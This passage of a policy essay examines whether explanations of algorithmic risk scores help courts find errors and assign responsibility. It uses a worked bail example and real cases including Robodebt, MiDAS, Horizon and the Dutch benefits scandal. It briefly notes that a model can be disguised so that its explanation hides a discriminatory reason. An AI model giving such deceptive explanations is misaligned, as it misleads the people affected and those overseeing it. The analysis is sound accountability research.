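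The Dublin results fit this argument well, since trust rose and the wish to appeal fell with no sign that people had become better at judging the decision. The argument is less convincing on the other functions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are mainly concerned with machines that replace a human decision-maker. In court, a judge usually still makes the decision, and a duty to explain why she relied on a score could make her think about it more carefully. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might also influence the people who design and use a system, but expect the effect to be small.

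Critics also underestimate what a simple explanation can do for due process. A defence lawyer needs no technical training to follow a counterfactual and check the entry it names. In the LSAT experiment, written explanations also made lay people better at correcting the AI. In both cases, the reader can test a claim in the explanation. The criticism fully applies to explanations that give the reader nothing to check, such as a general description of the technology or a confident paragraph about factors whose influence the reader cannot verify.

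### Reasons as a form of respect

Research on procedural fairness suggests instead that giving people reasons is valuable even if it never changes a result, because it treats them as entitled to understand and criticise what the state does to them. A litigant who loses in a country's highest court has no further appeal, but it would still be wrong for the court to give only a one-word decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept this point about human decisions.

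There is some evidence that litigants would see it this way. In the Dublin study, feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship. In earlier experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that a hearing and an interpretable decision each helped narrow the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. They add that this matters in practice, since people obey the law partly because they see it as fair.

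But people can feel respected when they are not. A court that gives a man a false account of why he is in jail deceives him, even if the account makes him feel better. Surveys cannot detect this, because participants who believe a false explanation will answer as they would if it were true. The argument from respect therefore supports giving honest reasons, but it does not justify a post-hoc explanation that nobody has tested for faithfulness.

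The kind of reason a person receives also matters. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people see a decision system as expressing the intentions and values of the institution that uses it, and that they want the institution to justify the result as well as explain how the system produced it. An account of what caused a score can't justify the result, so the judge has to provide the justification.

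## Can an explanation show who is responsible for an error?

Suppose a clerk attached another man's missed court date to our defendant's record, and he spent three weeks in jail because of it. The question of who is responsible could mean four different things:

- Who caused the error? The clerk did, by opening the wrong record.
- Who had a duty to prevent it? Perhaps the agency that employs the clerk, which could have made staff check dates of birth.
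- Who deserves blame? Possibly nobody, if the two men share a name and a birthday and the clerk followed every rule.
- Who owes compensation? That depends on local law, and it need not be anyone who deserves blame.

Ordinary people also separate these questions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants thought a bad outcome would have been least likely without the AI system, but on average blamed its developer most.

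An explanation of a score could help answer the question of cause, but the other three questions depend on what people knew, what they had promised and what the law required of them.

### Four faults behind the same score

The system in the worked example estimated the defendant's risk of missing court at 0.60, because he had missed a court date and had a pending charge. It labelled him high risk because the threshold was 0.50. Any of four faults could have caused that label. In each case below, everything else is correct.

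The missed court date on his record is another man's. With the correct record, his risk would have been 0.20. The agency that keeps the record is responsible for the error. The evidence is the original court file and something that links it to the other man, such as fingerprints.

The 60% estimate is wrong. People with both inputs fail to appear 35% of the time, so he should have been below the threshold. The developer is responsible for the wrong estimate, and so is the county if it never tested the system on its own cases. Showing the error requires outcomes for a large number of released people with both inputs. If 7 out of 20 missed court, the true rate could still plausibly be above 50%, but if 70 out of 200 did, it almost certainly isn't. Even the larger sample covers only people whom judges released, so 35% is too low for the whole group if judges held the people least likely to appear.

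The county may have set the threshold too low. Suppose the developer recommended applying the label to scores of 0.70 or higher, but county officials chose 0.50. The officials are responsible for that choice, and the evidence for it is in minutes, contracts and the history of the system's settings. Whether 0.50 was too low is a question of policy or law, not arithmetic.

Suppose a judge signs an order without looking at the file, which contains a hospital letter showing that the defendant missed his hearing because he was in surgery. The judge has to answer to an appeal court, and the evidence is the transcript of the hearing and a log of when she opened the file and when she signed the order. Such logs are imperfect, because a judge may read a paper copy or open the file without reading it.

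With a clean record as the reference, SHAP gives 0.30 to the missed court date and 0.20 to the pending charge in all four cases. The system received the same inputs and did the same calculation each time, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of that calculation cannot show which fault occurred.

| Fault | Who has to answer | Evidence needed | What the attribution reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another man's missed court date | Agency that keeps the record | Original court file, proof of identity | That the entry counted, which helps if he knows it isn't his |
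| 60% estimate instead of 35% | Developer, and the county if it did no testing | Outcomes for many released people with both inputs | Nothing |
| Threshold of 0.50 | County officials | Minutes, contract, history of settings | Nothing |
| Unread file | Judge | Transcript, log of use | Nothing |

The defendant can discover the mistaken entry only because he knows where he was on the day of the hearing. The attribution shows that the entry is worth disputing. If he has missed several hearings over the years and doesn't remember the dates, he may not notice anything wrong.

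A counterfactual explanation comes a little closer to answering what a court would ask. In their experiment *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught mock jurors three simplified tests from American negligence law: whether the person took less care than a reasonable person would, whether the harm would have happened without their actions, and whether they could have foreseen it. The statement that the defendant's risk would have been 0.20 without the missed court date helps to answer the second question, although the judge might still have detained him. It doesn't help to show how careful the clerk was or what the clerk could have foreseen.

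An expert could also keep the inputs the same, raise the threshold to 0.70 and run the case again. This would show that the county's choice of threshold determined the label. But somebody would first have to suspect the threshold, and counterfactual methods normally hold it fixed.

### Explanations as a means of control

The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the purpose of requiring AI to be explainable is to keep people in meaningful control of its decisions. He holds that only human beings can be morally accountable, and that a person who knows which considerations led to an output can accept, ignore, challenge or overrule it.

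He compares the system to a police officer who tells a judge that an offender is high-risk. When the judge asks why, the officer might say that the woman threatened to do more harm once she was free, and the judge may then accept the label. But if the officer says that she is dark-skinned and looks menacing, the judge should reject it. Without the reason, the judge can't responsibly accept or reject the label.

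On this view, an explanation both shows who was already responsible and gives the judge information that makes it fair to hold her to account. Once she has read that the missed court date raised the score, she can't easily excuse herself for never asking why the defendant missed it. This is a benefit in the case of the unread file, because the explanation gave her a reason to look for the hospital letter.

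Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the person who uses the system, because she has the expertise to judge it. A loan applicant, for example, may learn that his debts counted against him without knowing whether they should have. The argument is reasonable for questions of expertise but not for questions of fact. A judge cannot tell that a missed hearing listed against the defendant was in fact another man's, while the defendant may see it at once, so both need the explanation.

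He also distinguishes explanations of a particular output from general information about the model, such as its training data, test results and designers' intentions. He says this general information is not what people mean when they demand explainable AI. He may be right about what people demand, but this is the information that would expose the 60% estimate.

Robbins opposes a general requirement that AI be explainable, partly because he sees a catch-22 in it. A person can evaluate an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if she knows them, programmers could write them into ordinary software, and nobody would need machine learning.

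Robbins's objection is too broad. A judge can know that missed hearings are a proper consideration and race is not, without knowing how much a missed hearing raises the risk. After people choose the factors, they can use data to estimate the size of each effect, and the result can be as simple as the PSA's points table. The objection works better as a warning about systems that search thousands of inputs for patterns, because no judge has a view in advance on whether most of those patterns are acceptable.

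### Can an explanation draw blame away from people?

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations could obscure human responsibility. People assign blame partly on the basis of someone's reasons for acting. A system that offers reasons may therefore seem to have acted on them, and attract blame that belongs to its developers. An explanation can also make a system seem more capable, and people tend to blame whoever seems able to have prevented the harm.

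Lima and colleagues think the person affected could also be blamed. A counterfactual such as "If you had not missed a court date, you would not have been high risk" can sound like a reproach. If the fault lies in the developer's 60% estimate, the statement still describes the system accurately, but it draws attention to the defendant's behaviour and away from the estimate. The researchers warn that a developer could choose such explanations to shift attention in this way.

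This was a prediction based on philosophy and psychological research about blame. Three of the four researchers then tested part of it in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three experiments with a total of 1,153 participants in the United States.

In the first, 209 people read about a technology firm whose AI system had rejected Taylor, an applicant for a software developer job. One group read no explanation. Another read that the system had rejected Taylor for lacking experience, and a third read that it had rejected Taylor for being a woman. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and the firm deserved.

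The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, were about a hospital whose system classified an emergency patient as non-critical. After eight hours, the patient either received medication or died. The explanations again varied, and the last experiment included race-based explanations that a hospital might lawfully use.

In the three experiments combined, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the AI system, the developer or the user. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a smaller extent, the user, but had almost no effect on blame for the AI system. The patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital.

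How much participants blamed the AI system depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Those who thought it could also blamed the developer slightly more, so they do not seem to have shifted blame from the developer to the machine.

These results are evidence against both the hope that explanations help people find the responsible human and the fear that they make the machine a scapegoat. Blame depended on whether the explanation revealed something wrong. "Because she is a woman" reveals discrimination. But a reader can't tell from "because he missed a court date" that the record is mistaken and someone else missed it. A developer who wants to avoid blame would therefore do better to hide a discriminatory reason than to withhold explanations altogether, and the disguised COMPAS model described earlier shows that hiding one is technically possible.

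The experiments are limited because the explanations were one sentence long and the AI system made the decision alone, which does not happen in most courts. More importantly, Lima and colleagues never asked participants how much Taylor was to blame, so their prediction that explanations shift blame onto the person affected remains untested.

Nguyen and colleagues did ask about the victim's share of fault, but not about explanations. Their 199 American participants acted as jurors in stories where a generative AI system was involved in accidental harm, such as the loss of a company's data. Each participant judged two of the four stories, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some fault in at least one story. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system isn't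 a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer, 45% to the user and nothing to the AI system. The deployer's share fell even though the system's 15% was now divided among the other three. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $75,000. If the deployer had taken on the system's 15%, the victim would have received $90,000.

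This participant was not typical, but many others shifted blame in the same direction. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Scaling up everyone's original share in proportion would produce much of this shift, but in 26 of 95 answers the shift was larger than that. No comparison group answered twice with the AI system still on the list, so some of these changes may be second thoughts. Still, a court can't assume that blame for a machine will automatically pass to the company behind it.

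### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

Sometimes it may be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias (2004) introduced this idea in *The responsibility gap*, which starts from the principle that a person is responsible for something only if she has control over it, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and could choose differently.

The instructions for an ordinary machine determine who has control over it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias argues that this doesn't work for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered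 its own settings since installation. The error wasn't a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

The argument applies less well to a risk score. The system in our example does not change between one defendant and the next, so the county can test the version it uses. The developer could have found out that the rate was 35%, even though it can't foresee what will happen to this particular man. With ordinary care, somebody could have discovered each of the four faults. Systems that update themselves, or that a supplier replaces without notice, are closer to Matthias's lift. A court that uses one would at least have to record which version produced each output.

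A gap in responsibility does remain when nobody has made a mistake. If the 60% estimate is correct, 40% of the people with that score would have come to court. A man in that group has been seriously harmed, but the clerk, the developer and the judge may all have done their jobs properly. Matthias says that in such cases society as a whole decides to accept a risky technology for its benefits.

That answer is too vague for a courtroom, because particular people decided that a 60% risk was enough to justify detention. Lima and colleagues cite the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who argues that gaps in responsibility come from human decisions about how to build and use a system rather than from the technology. By her argument, responsibility in our example lies with the officials who set the threshold and the judge who applied it. They may not deserve blame, but they can still have a duty to justify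 the policy.

Matthias also considers having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for his example, a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because the system is meant for places without an expert. Courts have an expert, the judge, and giving her the final decision seems to close the gap.

### Or does the nearest person take the blame?

Elish (2019), an anthropologist, explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* why this solution can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

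One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that should have stayed on, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

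Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's software was in control. But within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

A judge has far more authority than a safety driver, and it would be fair to blame her for not reading a file. But it would be unfair to blame her for the 60% estimate, because no amount of care at a hearing would reveal that the true rate was 35%. An explanation could make this unfairness worse, because the county could later point out that the judge received a full account of the score and approved it anyway, although nothing in that account would have helped her find the mistake. A county could avoid this by stating in advance which errors it expects the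 judge to catch and which it is responsible for catching itself. The same applies to the clerks and court officers who operate these tools and have less power to defend themselves.

Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. She discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. She attributes this to the months of investigation that had traced the fault to the software by the time the story became public. If she is right, operators are least likely to be blamed when somebody has collected technical evidence before the public starts looking for a culprit.

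Her evidence consists of a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot show how often operators take the blame. Experiments have produced mixed results. Lima and colleagues found that people blamed both developers and users heavily. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that participants assigned slightly more responsibility to people who followed an AI system's advice than to people who followed a human's. The difference was about two points and didn't affect how much participants punished either group.

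### Explanations for someone who has to prove a fault

Most explanations are meant to help the reader understand an output. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) propose designing them for legal disputes as well. They identify three groups with different needs: decision makers such as doctors or judges, the people subject to the decision, and the lawyers who represent either side.

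They also distinguish two kinds of information. *Legally informative* information is about the law, such as a person's rights. *Legally actionable* information is other information that can support a legal claim, such as a doctor's notes in a malpractice case. For our defendant, the deadline for requesting a review would be legally informative, and the log showing that the judge never opened his file would be legally actionable.

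Mansi and colleagues want developers and lawyers to jointly study lawsuits and reported incidents to find out what such explanations should contain. The plan is sensible, but they illustrate it only with a discussion of medical AI and have not built or tested such an explanation. They also cite a study of public defenders who struggled to build a case against forensic software even with access to evaluations of its performance, so more disclosure alone will not be enough.

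A related question is whether explanations should describe a system in general or a specific output. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) gives an example of each from the courts. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but offers only a general description of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system based on a language model, assesses whether a case has a basis in law and gives specific reasons for its answer.

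The four faults suggest that a litigant needs both specific and general explanations, although legal writers often consider specific ones more useful for contesting a decision. A specific explanation could help him find the incorrect entry in his record, but only general information about testing could reveal the wrong estimate. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that the choice between them depends on whether the law lets people contest decisions to correct errors or to respect the litigant. For someone who has to prove a fault, correcting errors is clearly the more important purpose.

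In their 2022 article, Lima and colleagues recommend keeping records at every stage of a system's life, following a framework by the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe and others. These records match the faults quite closely. Commissioning records would show who chose the threshold and why, building and testing records would show where the 60% came from, and logs of use would show what the judge opened.

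A useful page for our defendant would therefore contain much more than two numbers from SHAP. It would list the court file number behind each entry, so that his lawyer could check whose missed hearing it was. Next to the 60%, it would show how many released people the figure is based on and how many of them failed to appear. It would also identify the body that set the threshold and give the place and deadline for objecting. This requires no new method of explaining AI, but someone has to collect the information before the dispute begins.

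The county has little reason to do so, because it would be preparing evidence against itself. Mansi and colleagues see the same problem in health insurance, where companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to the people who buy a system but not to patients who want to challenge a refusal. Lima and colleagues conclude that voluntary principles won't work, and that legislation should set the duties of developers and users in advance.

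## What exposed the errors in past cases?

The invented county has real counterparts. Since the late 1990s, public bodies in several countries have used faulty software to cut people's benefits, demand money from them or prosecute them. Most of these systems were not AI:

| System | What officials used it for | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho's budget tool | Limiting spending on disabled adults | Spreadsheet |
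| MiDAS (Michigan) | Finding unemployment benefit fraud | Fixed rules, applied automatically |
| Robodebt (Australia) | Calculating welfare debts | Data matching and division |
| Childcare benefits model (Netherlands) | Choosing applications to investigate | Machine learning |
| SyRI (Netherlands) | Flagging possible fraud | Kept secret |
| Horizon (United Kingdom) | Branch accounts, later used as evidence | Accounting software |
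| ChatGPT and Perplexity (United States) | Research and drafting for two court orders | Large language models |

The calculations in the Idaho, Michigan and Australian cases were simple enough for anyone to do by hand. If people still struggled to find or prove the errors, something other than complexity stopped them, and someone dealing with a neural network will face the same obstacles as well as the complexity. These cases can't show how well methods like SHAP would have worked, because no one used them.

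### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, pays for services that let Idaho adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, and a program converts them into a spending limit. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho in *K.W. v. Armstrong* describes how the program calculated the limit for one woman, K.C. It started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued this way through the rest of the form.

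This model is interpretable only to someone who has the list of amounts. Idaho refused to disclose the list, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the participants. The state changed the formula in July 2011, and many of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme then received lower budgets. The notices gave the new figure but no reason for the drop, according to Midpage's summary of a later appeal. The plaintiffs complained of cuts of up to 42%, Courthouse News reported.

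The plaintiffs sued in 2012. The court blocked the cuts because people could not contest a reduction without knowing the reason for it, and ordered the state to release documents about the calculation. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also question the department's analyst under oath.

The state started with the records of 3,512 participants and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The state eventually based the formula on 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. Officials estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15% of participants too little, but they had never checked. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered by hand before the state abolished that review.

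As with the invented county's 60% estimate, a full explanation of K.C.'s budget would not have revealed the bad data behind it. But the participants first won in court because the explanation was missing, and that win helped them obtain the documents.

Participants also needed permission to use what they found. Assessors scored each person in a 20-page booklet and copied the results by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at the booklet but not copy it or produce it at an appeal hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright. The court held that this restriction made errors impossible to prove.

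The department had to answer as an institution, paying $400,234 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees and agreeing in 2016 to build a new tool. It chose one whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual, and when the court ruled in the participants' favour, the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge held the department in contempt for missing its deadline, though he accepted that it had made serious efforts. Idaho was still choosing a replacement that September, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Disclosure exposed the fault within about four years, but the state had not replaced the tool ten years later.

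### The same bad arithmetic in Michigan and Australia

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. An agency that knows only her yearly income divides it by 26 and concludes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight. She now seems to have hidden $13,000 of earnings while on benefits, although she reported everything correctly.

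Michigan made a similar mistake with quarterly earnings. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system produced about 50,000 findings of fraud, and the state later confirmed that more than 20,000 were false. Of the findings that no human had reviewed, 93% were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people had been affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

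Many claimants received a questionnaire through an online account they no longer used, and the system could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The notices alleged fraud without giving the facts behind the allegation. The state then seized wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers for the unemployed saw client after client face the same unexplained accusation, and lawsuits followed in 2015. The 93% figure came from the state's own re-examination of past cases. Michigan acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*). A judge approved the $20 million settlement, which covered about 3,000 people, in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Four claimants also sued the contractors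 behind the software and settled for $180,000 (InsuranceNewsNet).

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used yearly tax data. Head (2026), in *Australian Robodebt coverup deepens*, puts the number of people wrongly accused of owing money at about 450,000. Officials told welfare recipients that their declared income didn't match tax records and left them to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

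Individual appeals uncovered the fault early. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. But these rulings were private, and the government neither appealed against them nor stopped the scheme. Campaigners and journalists collected people's stories. In a Federal Court case in November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A royal commission then used its power to obtain documents and question witnesses, and reported in 2023 on what officials had known.

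It was harder to settle who was responsible. The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its investigation of the scheme in 2017. NACC cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison.

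NACC's powers helped it find out what happened, but it did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they had made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. Taxpayers have borne most of the cost, including a further A$475 million in compensation that the government agreed to in September 2025.

### Two Dutch systems

The Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents receiving childcare benefits as fraudsters, or made them repay years of benefits over mistakes as small as a missing signature. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, with the applicant's Dutch citizenship or lack of it as one of the inputs. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official who examined the highest-scoring applications received no information about why a score was high.

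The model was only one cause of the harm. Much of it came from a harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019, and from officials' own pursuit of groups they suspected. A good explanation of each score might have alerted an official to the use of nationality, but it would not have stopped the authority from demanding the full amount back.

Parents often learned only that they owed money, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that many parents who used the same childcare agency had lost their benefits at the same time. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws used documents and worked with members of parliament to show how widespread the problem was. The data protection authority, which had the power to inspect the systems,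 found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The government resigned after a parliamentary committee published its report that December. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case. Officials were still processing compensation claims in 2025.

SyRI, a separate system, combined records from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government used it in poor neighbourhoods and did not automatically tell residents that it had analysed their data or flagged them. Civil rights groups and others sued without having to show that the system had wrongly flagged anyone. The state said that SyRI was not self-learning but would not disclose the model or its risk indicators, so the court could not check this claim.

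In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. In the other cases people proved the fault only after they had been harmed, but here the lack of an explanation was enough to stop the system. As a result, the public never learned how many mistakes SyRI had made, and no official had to answer for any of them.

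### The Post Office and its reliable computer

Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, over shortfalls in their accounts. The evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon could create a shortfall when no money was missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including those in cases brought by other prosecutors. Helpline staff told many subpostmasters who called that nobody else had the problem.

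English law made the figures hard to challenge. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a 1984 Act required anyone who relied on a computer-generated document to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

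According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, a defendant can in principle rebut the presumption with little evidence, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer evidence is reliable. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of bugs, while a subpostmaster had only the figures on her screen and her own knowledge that she had not taken the money.

*Computer Weekly* published the first subpostmasters' stories in 2009, and independent accountants reported problems in 2013, but the Post Office continued to defend its Horizon system. The errors were finally exposed by a civil action brought by 555 subpostmasters, who had outside funding and obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*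 (Bentham's Gaze) argues that Horizon's unreliability would not have come out without this action, because earlier challenges had failed to rebut the presumption.

A television drama in January 2024 then created pressure for a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. The government has paid compensation. The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, when police were still investigating individuals. Other prosecutions remain unresolved, including roughly 100 that the benefits department brought against subpostmasters and has been slow to review (Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026)).

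The presumption still applies. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on it. The ministry proposed to limit any reform to software-generated material, including AI output, and to exclude material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. Forensic programs such as STRmix would presumably be covered.

In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption and requiring courts to be satisfied that disputed computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew the proposal after the minister favoured changing court rules instead (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot said changing the rules would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, and cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India. Lord Beamish said that the first case about Capture, the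 Post Office's earlier accounting software, was going to the Court of Appeal, and that the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament).

In explaining its caution, the government blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that a different presumption would not protect courts from parties who mislead them, DIGIT reports. That is true of parties determined to lie, but a prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must at least look for known errors, and would find it harder to claim later that nobody had asked about them. Baroness Kidron raised a more basic problem when she asked how people can contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. Abolishing the presumption would ease this problem, but defendants would still need disclosure.

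### Two court orders with invented contents

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious mistakes. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had included made-up quotations in an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order, which affected schools across the state, mentioned parties and allegations unconnected with the case (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025)).

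The parties did not learn at first that AI was involved. Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" in an order that August. Both judges gave a fuller account in October, after Senator Charles Grassley had written to them. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against a policy the judge had until then communicated only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help with drafting, and called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". Both said that an early draft had entered the public record without the usual checks.

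Neither judge explained why the model had invented the text, but no explanation was needed to find the errors, because the opposing lawyers could check whether the quotations appeared in the cited judgments. Responsibility was equally clear, because a judge answers for an order issued in his name. Both judges tightened their procedures. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

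The remaining gaps concern people rather than software. Neither judge said who had posted the draft or whether he had read it himself. The errors were also unusually easy to catch because both sides had lawyers and the mistakes were visible in the text. If a chatbot's summary had instead left out a witness's best point, there would have been no false quotation to reveal the error.

### Which methods found the faults?

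None of these faults came to light because an agency honestly explained an individual output to the person it affected. That is weak evidence against such explanations, because hardly anyone received one. If each Robodebt notice had said "We divided your yearly income by 26", many recipients would have seen the mistake immediately. But in the Horizon cases, an explanation that listed the transactions behind a shortfall could have repeated the errors in the ledger.

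Individual complaints achieved little until someone compared them, as lawyers did in Michigan and the Netherlands and journalists did in Britain. A subpostmaster who believed she was the only one affected had reason to doubt herself rather than Horizon, until she learned that hundreds of others had the same story. For exposing errors, a list of other people's complaints may be more useful than a detailed account of one's own case.

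People suspected errors after making comparisons, then proved them once they had access to internal records. In Idaho and in the Horizon litigation, most of the proof came from court-ordered disclosure. Audits exposed errors when the auditor could inspect the system or re-examine old decisions, as the Dutch regulator and the state of Michigan did. The Australian ombudsman relied partly on what officials said, and one official misled the investigation. The public inquiries came late and were more useful for establishing who had known about a fault than for discovering it.

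All this evidence comes from errors that somebody discovered. They were mostly large and repeated, and the victims could often show that they had not earned the money or committed the fraud. A defendant detained because of an inflated risk score can't show that he would have come to court, so thousands of such errors might never produce a scandal. Looking only at discovered errors also makes individual explanations seem less useful than they are. When a clerk shows someone the entry that counted against him and promptly corrects it, there is no lawsuit or inquiry to study.

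## What explanation does European law require?

European Union law contains two rights to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that software makes without real human involvement. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right that also covers decisions a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, such as a ruling by a judge who has read a risk score. The AI Act therefore matters more for courts, but its right is untested, and litigants probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

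The rules on automated decisions began with a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A 1995 directive turned this into a general right, and the GDPR kept that right in Article 22.

### When the GDPR right applies

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can at least give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

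Suppose a tenant who is behind on her rent asks to pay the arrears in instalments, and software scores how likely she is to keep up the payments. If the housing company's system refuses her automatically, Article 22 applies. It also applies if an employee signs every refusal without thinking about it, because the 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token review. But if the dispute reaches court and a judge weighs the score along with the tenant's payslips and testimony, the court's decision is not solely automated.

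The GDPR's rules on automated decisions also cover systems that don't use AI. They would apply to a European agency that divided people's yearly income by 26 and sent out debt notices without a human check, as Australia did.

A person who receives such a decision can use Article 15(1)(h) to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the decision means for her. Lawyers argued for years over whether this entitled her to an explanation of the decision in her case or only to a general description of the system.

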